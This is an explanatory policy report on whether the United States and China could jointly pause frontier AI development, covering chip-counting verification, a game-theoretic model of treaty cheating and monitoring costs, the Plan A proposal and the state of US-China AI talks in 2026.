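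The years 2028 and 2029 look especially risky because Taiwan will have held its election, the US will still depend on the island for most of its advanced chips, and AGI could be close if Hassabis is right. But nobody can separate the effect of AI from Beijing's other motives. If the competition for compute raised the yearly chance of war from 10 to 11 percent, forecasters couldn't detect the change. It would still add about $100 billion a year to the expected loss from war, based on Bloomberg Economics' estimate of what a US-China war would cost.

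## Could the two countries slow down together?

The United States and China could pause AI development together for much longer than either could alone, and inspectors could verify most of a pause by counting chips. But the two governments aren't publicly negotiating a pause. As of early December 2026, they have agreed only to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep humans involved in major military decisions.

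A joint pause is safer mainly because it can last longer. In Gan's economic model, a 12-month American pause spent on safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent, and a 12-month joint pause cuts it to 27 percent. But the US would lose its lead if it paused alone for more than a year. A joint pause could continue, reducing the risk to 7 percent after 24 months and 2.3 percent after 36. Like the earlier figures, these assume that the danger from both programs ends once either country finishes. If the danger continues, even a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79 percent risk.

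### What inspectors would count

An agreement has to limit something that each side can check. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations advisory brief, considers compute one of the most promising candidates, for much the same reasons that governments chose chips for export controls.

Inspectors could start by visiting data centers to count the chips and set up cameras to check that none leave, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes. They would need permission to enter but no new technology. Later, chips could report their own location, if both countries trusted the hardware.

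Inspectors would have to count the declared chips, confirm that a data center supposedly serving customers wasn't training a stronger model, and check that neither country had undeclared chips. Counting would be the easiest of these tasks. Satellites can find a site as large as Huawei's in Inner Mongolia, but many small sites would be harder to spot. ChinaTalk's high and low estimates of China's usable compute differ by 3 million H100e, about 35 times what the final training run of a near-frontier model might need. Inspectors with access to sales records would make better estimates than outside researchers, but smuggled chips lack reliable records.

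*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) identifies a tradeoff between transparency and security. An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a lab has paused might also see enough to help someone steal its models or sabotage its data center. American labs have more secrets worth stealing, while Chinese companies have more reason to hide where their chips came from, so both could resist inspections even if they meant to comply with a pause.

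### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* contains the most detailed proposal, called Plan A. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the US and China reach an agreement in 2029, a year before developers would otherwise have built superintelligence. AI then improves under supervision until it matches top human experts in 2035. The two countries pause at that level and resume development in 2040.

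During the pause, each country declares its compute, and inspectors count the chips and audit the data centers. Developers may train models only in audited clusters and must make their research transparent. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, calls the joint regulatory regime the plan's "linchpin" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked, so there would be no world regulator.

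According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of Daniel Kokotajlo's case for the plan, about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centers that countries could declare. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and later hardware would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. The plan is also meant to make new chips useless to a country that breaks the deal. Each side could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centers, or the countries could build them abroad, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that a rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory.

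According to the same summary, a secret project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. That is convincing while the open projects are moving, but much less so during a pause. If a country hid 1 percent of its chips, then by the square-root rule the secret project would work a tenth as fast as the whole country could. In a five-year pause it would make about six months' worth of full-speed progress, or more if its AI sped up the research, and that could be decisive at that stage.

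Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", but people who want faster AI progress have dismissed the plan's premise that superintelligence would destroy humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter agreement, in which a coalition led by the US and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research until development is safe, while people keep using today's AI. This proposal too relies heavily on verification, because the countries don't trust each other.

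### How long an agreement could hold

Gan models the temptation to cheat as a game in which each country either pauses or secretly keeps developing AI. Without monitoring, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

| What happens | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| It cheats and its rival keeps waiting | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while its rival cheats | 0.6 |

The payoffs assume that survival is worth 1 to each country and that strategic control is worth 4, which the two split equally unless one gets away with cheating. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Development subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, for example, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

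A country that detects cheating in time restarts its own program, and both then get 1.0. If *p* is the chance of timely detection, cheating doesn't pay as long as

1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*) ≤ 2.5,

which requires *p* to be at least 32 percent. Detection doesn't have to be likely, because a cheater gains only 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails.

For Chinese cheating, "in time" means before China catches up with the paused American frontier. If that takes *w* months and inspectors would find cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance of timely detection is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Deterrence therefore requires *m* to be at least 0.383/*w*. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and each gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing. Cooperation is worth its cost only if

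27 × 0.383/*w* ≤ 1.5,

so the catch-up time must be at least 6.9 months.

The catch-up time starts at 12 months but shrinks during the pause, because the best models stay the same while the countries keep adding chips. A secret project that starts later therefore has more compute to close the same gap.

| Month of the pause | China's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from cooperating |
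|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

After month 18.9, inspectors could still deter cheating, but inspections would cost more than the gain, so neither country would think them worth paying for. How soon this happens depends on the terms of the agreement and how evenly matched the countries are.

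| Change to the example | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|
| None | month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | it can't begin |
| The US needs two months to restart | month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | month 25.5 |
| China has as much compute as the US but is six months behind | it can't begin |

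In the second row, the 36-month length of the pause sets the limit. After month 31.8, a cheater could not catch up before the US restarted on schedule. In the last row, China catches up in only 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would let that agreement begin.

The catch-up time shrinks only because compute grows, so the countries could keep it constant by freezing their chip stocks as well. That would be expensive, because companies also need new chips to serve customers. Plan A's kill switches are a compromise that would let companies use new chips for as long as the agreement held.

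#### What the example assumes

Gan chose the payoffs, the risks and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so the 18.9 months are not a forecast. Gan also says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that China always has 12 months to respond to American cheating. If China's time to respond shrinks as American compute grows, cooperation could end at month 12.4.

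More seriously, the example probably understates the speed of Chinese research. If that research is about three times as fast as the example assumes, as China's share of compute suggests, Gan's results for faster followers imply that cooperation would last only about four months, or roughly a year and a half if monitoring cost half as much. Plan A's five-year pause would need much cheaper monitoring or strict control of new chips.

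Governments might also want more monitoring than the minimum needed to deter a rational rival, because at that level a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Catching 90 percent of cheaters would cost 5.2 in the example's units at the start of the pause, more than three times the gain from cooperating. The example may exaggerate how much cheating achieves, though, because it treats overtaking the paused leader as a victory. In Gan's simulation, the US restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first.

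Greater fear of AI doesn't always make the agreement stronger. If racing carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, a country that catches its rival cheating is better off waiting than restarting, so the rival has no reason to believe its threat to restart. In the model, the threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research have made racing less dangerous, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

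### Why either country would agree

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve each country's own interests. In their model, a country that races runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and one that pauses runs none. What the countries do depends on the size of the lead, how much better it is to win than to lose, how bad a catastrophe would be and how uncertain they are about what superintelligence requires. The model has four possible situations:

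- If both countries fear catastrophe enough, both pause.
- If they fear it somewhat less, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do so.
- If the leader fears it but the follower sees a chance to overtake, only the leader pauses.
- If both fear losing more than catastrophe, both race.

A simplified calculation shows how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a joint pause to be better than racing. Suppose the countries are equal, the winner gets everything, and racing against a paused rival guarantees victory but carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. If a safe victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −*C*, racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*. Pausing together gives each country an even chance of a safe victory later, which is worth 0.5. The pause is better if *C* is above about 2.3, so a catastrophe needn't be much worse than victory is good. But if the rival races anyway, pausing gives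 it the victory, so the countries still need some way to trust or check each other.

Roussel and colleagues note that what matters is how dangerous governments think superintelligence is, and they see signs that concern is rising. In one poll, 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The poll is reasonable evidence of American opinion but weak evidence of Xi Jinping's views, and Trump rejected a slowdown anyway.

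#### A deal that leaves China second

China has a particular reason to refuse a pause, because it would leave the US ahead. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing won't accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. Goldstein and Salib want Washington to be ready to threaten to throttle China's compute to win a mutual deal.

The threat could work because Chinese leaders would compare a deal with what they expect without one. A deal that kept the American advantage in compute at 7 times might look attractive next to the 12 times Rhodium Group projects under strict chip controls. But a threat gives China a reason to agree only if the US would refrain from carrying it out in return. The US began the throttling with its November 2026 rule on rented chips, without asking China to slow down, so it would now have to offer to loosen the rule.

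Throttling also has two opposing effects on how long an agreement could last. In Gan's model, cutting the speed of China's own research by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, which makes cheating easier to respond to. But a weaker China also expects less from the agreement. Cooperation ends at month 10.8 if China's share of strategic control is 45 percent, month 18.9 if it is 50 percent, and month 25.7 if it is 55 percent.

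The US therefore has a reason to combine a large lead with generous terms. It could, for example, keep China's stock of training chips small but promise Chinese companies access to compute for serving customers. Inspectors would have to make sure the companies used it only for that purpose. American politicians who want lasting dominance would probably oppose the promise.

### What the governments have agreed so far

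At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the US and China agreed to hold new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argued such talks would also give Washington useful information about China's progress and vulnerabilities. The first session took place in September, as part of trade talks in the US (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026). 华尔街见闻 reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the session in New York.

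Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) still calls it AI. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. By mid-November the governments still hadn't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

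The next session was due in November, and it is unclear whether officials held it. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The dialogue involves no commitment to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)).

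After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. He also said that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The military agreement could prevent a disastrous mistake, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

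Trump has been less willing than Xi to go further. By October 2, within a week of the September announcement, he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026)). In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against its risks (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Xi risks little by calling for coordination while Trump refuses it, so his position isn't strong evidence that China would accept inspections.

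Distrust over chips makes an agreement harder. Washington filed its rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new restrictions to test the two countries' improved relations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Britain hopes to win support for a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 G20 presidency. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the plan on November 30 in a statement titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The independent checks would help a later slowdown most, because inspectors could gain experience before either country had to rely on them to verify a pause.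 But the US would have to let the inspectors in, which is unlikely for now because Trump opposes global rules.
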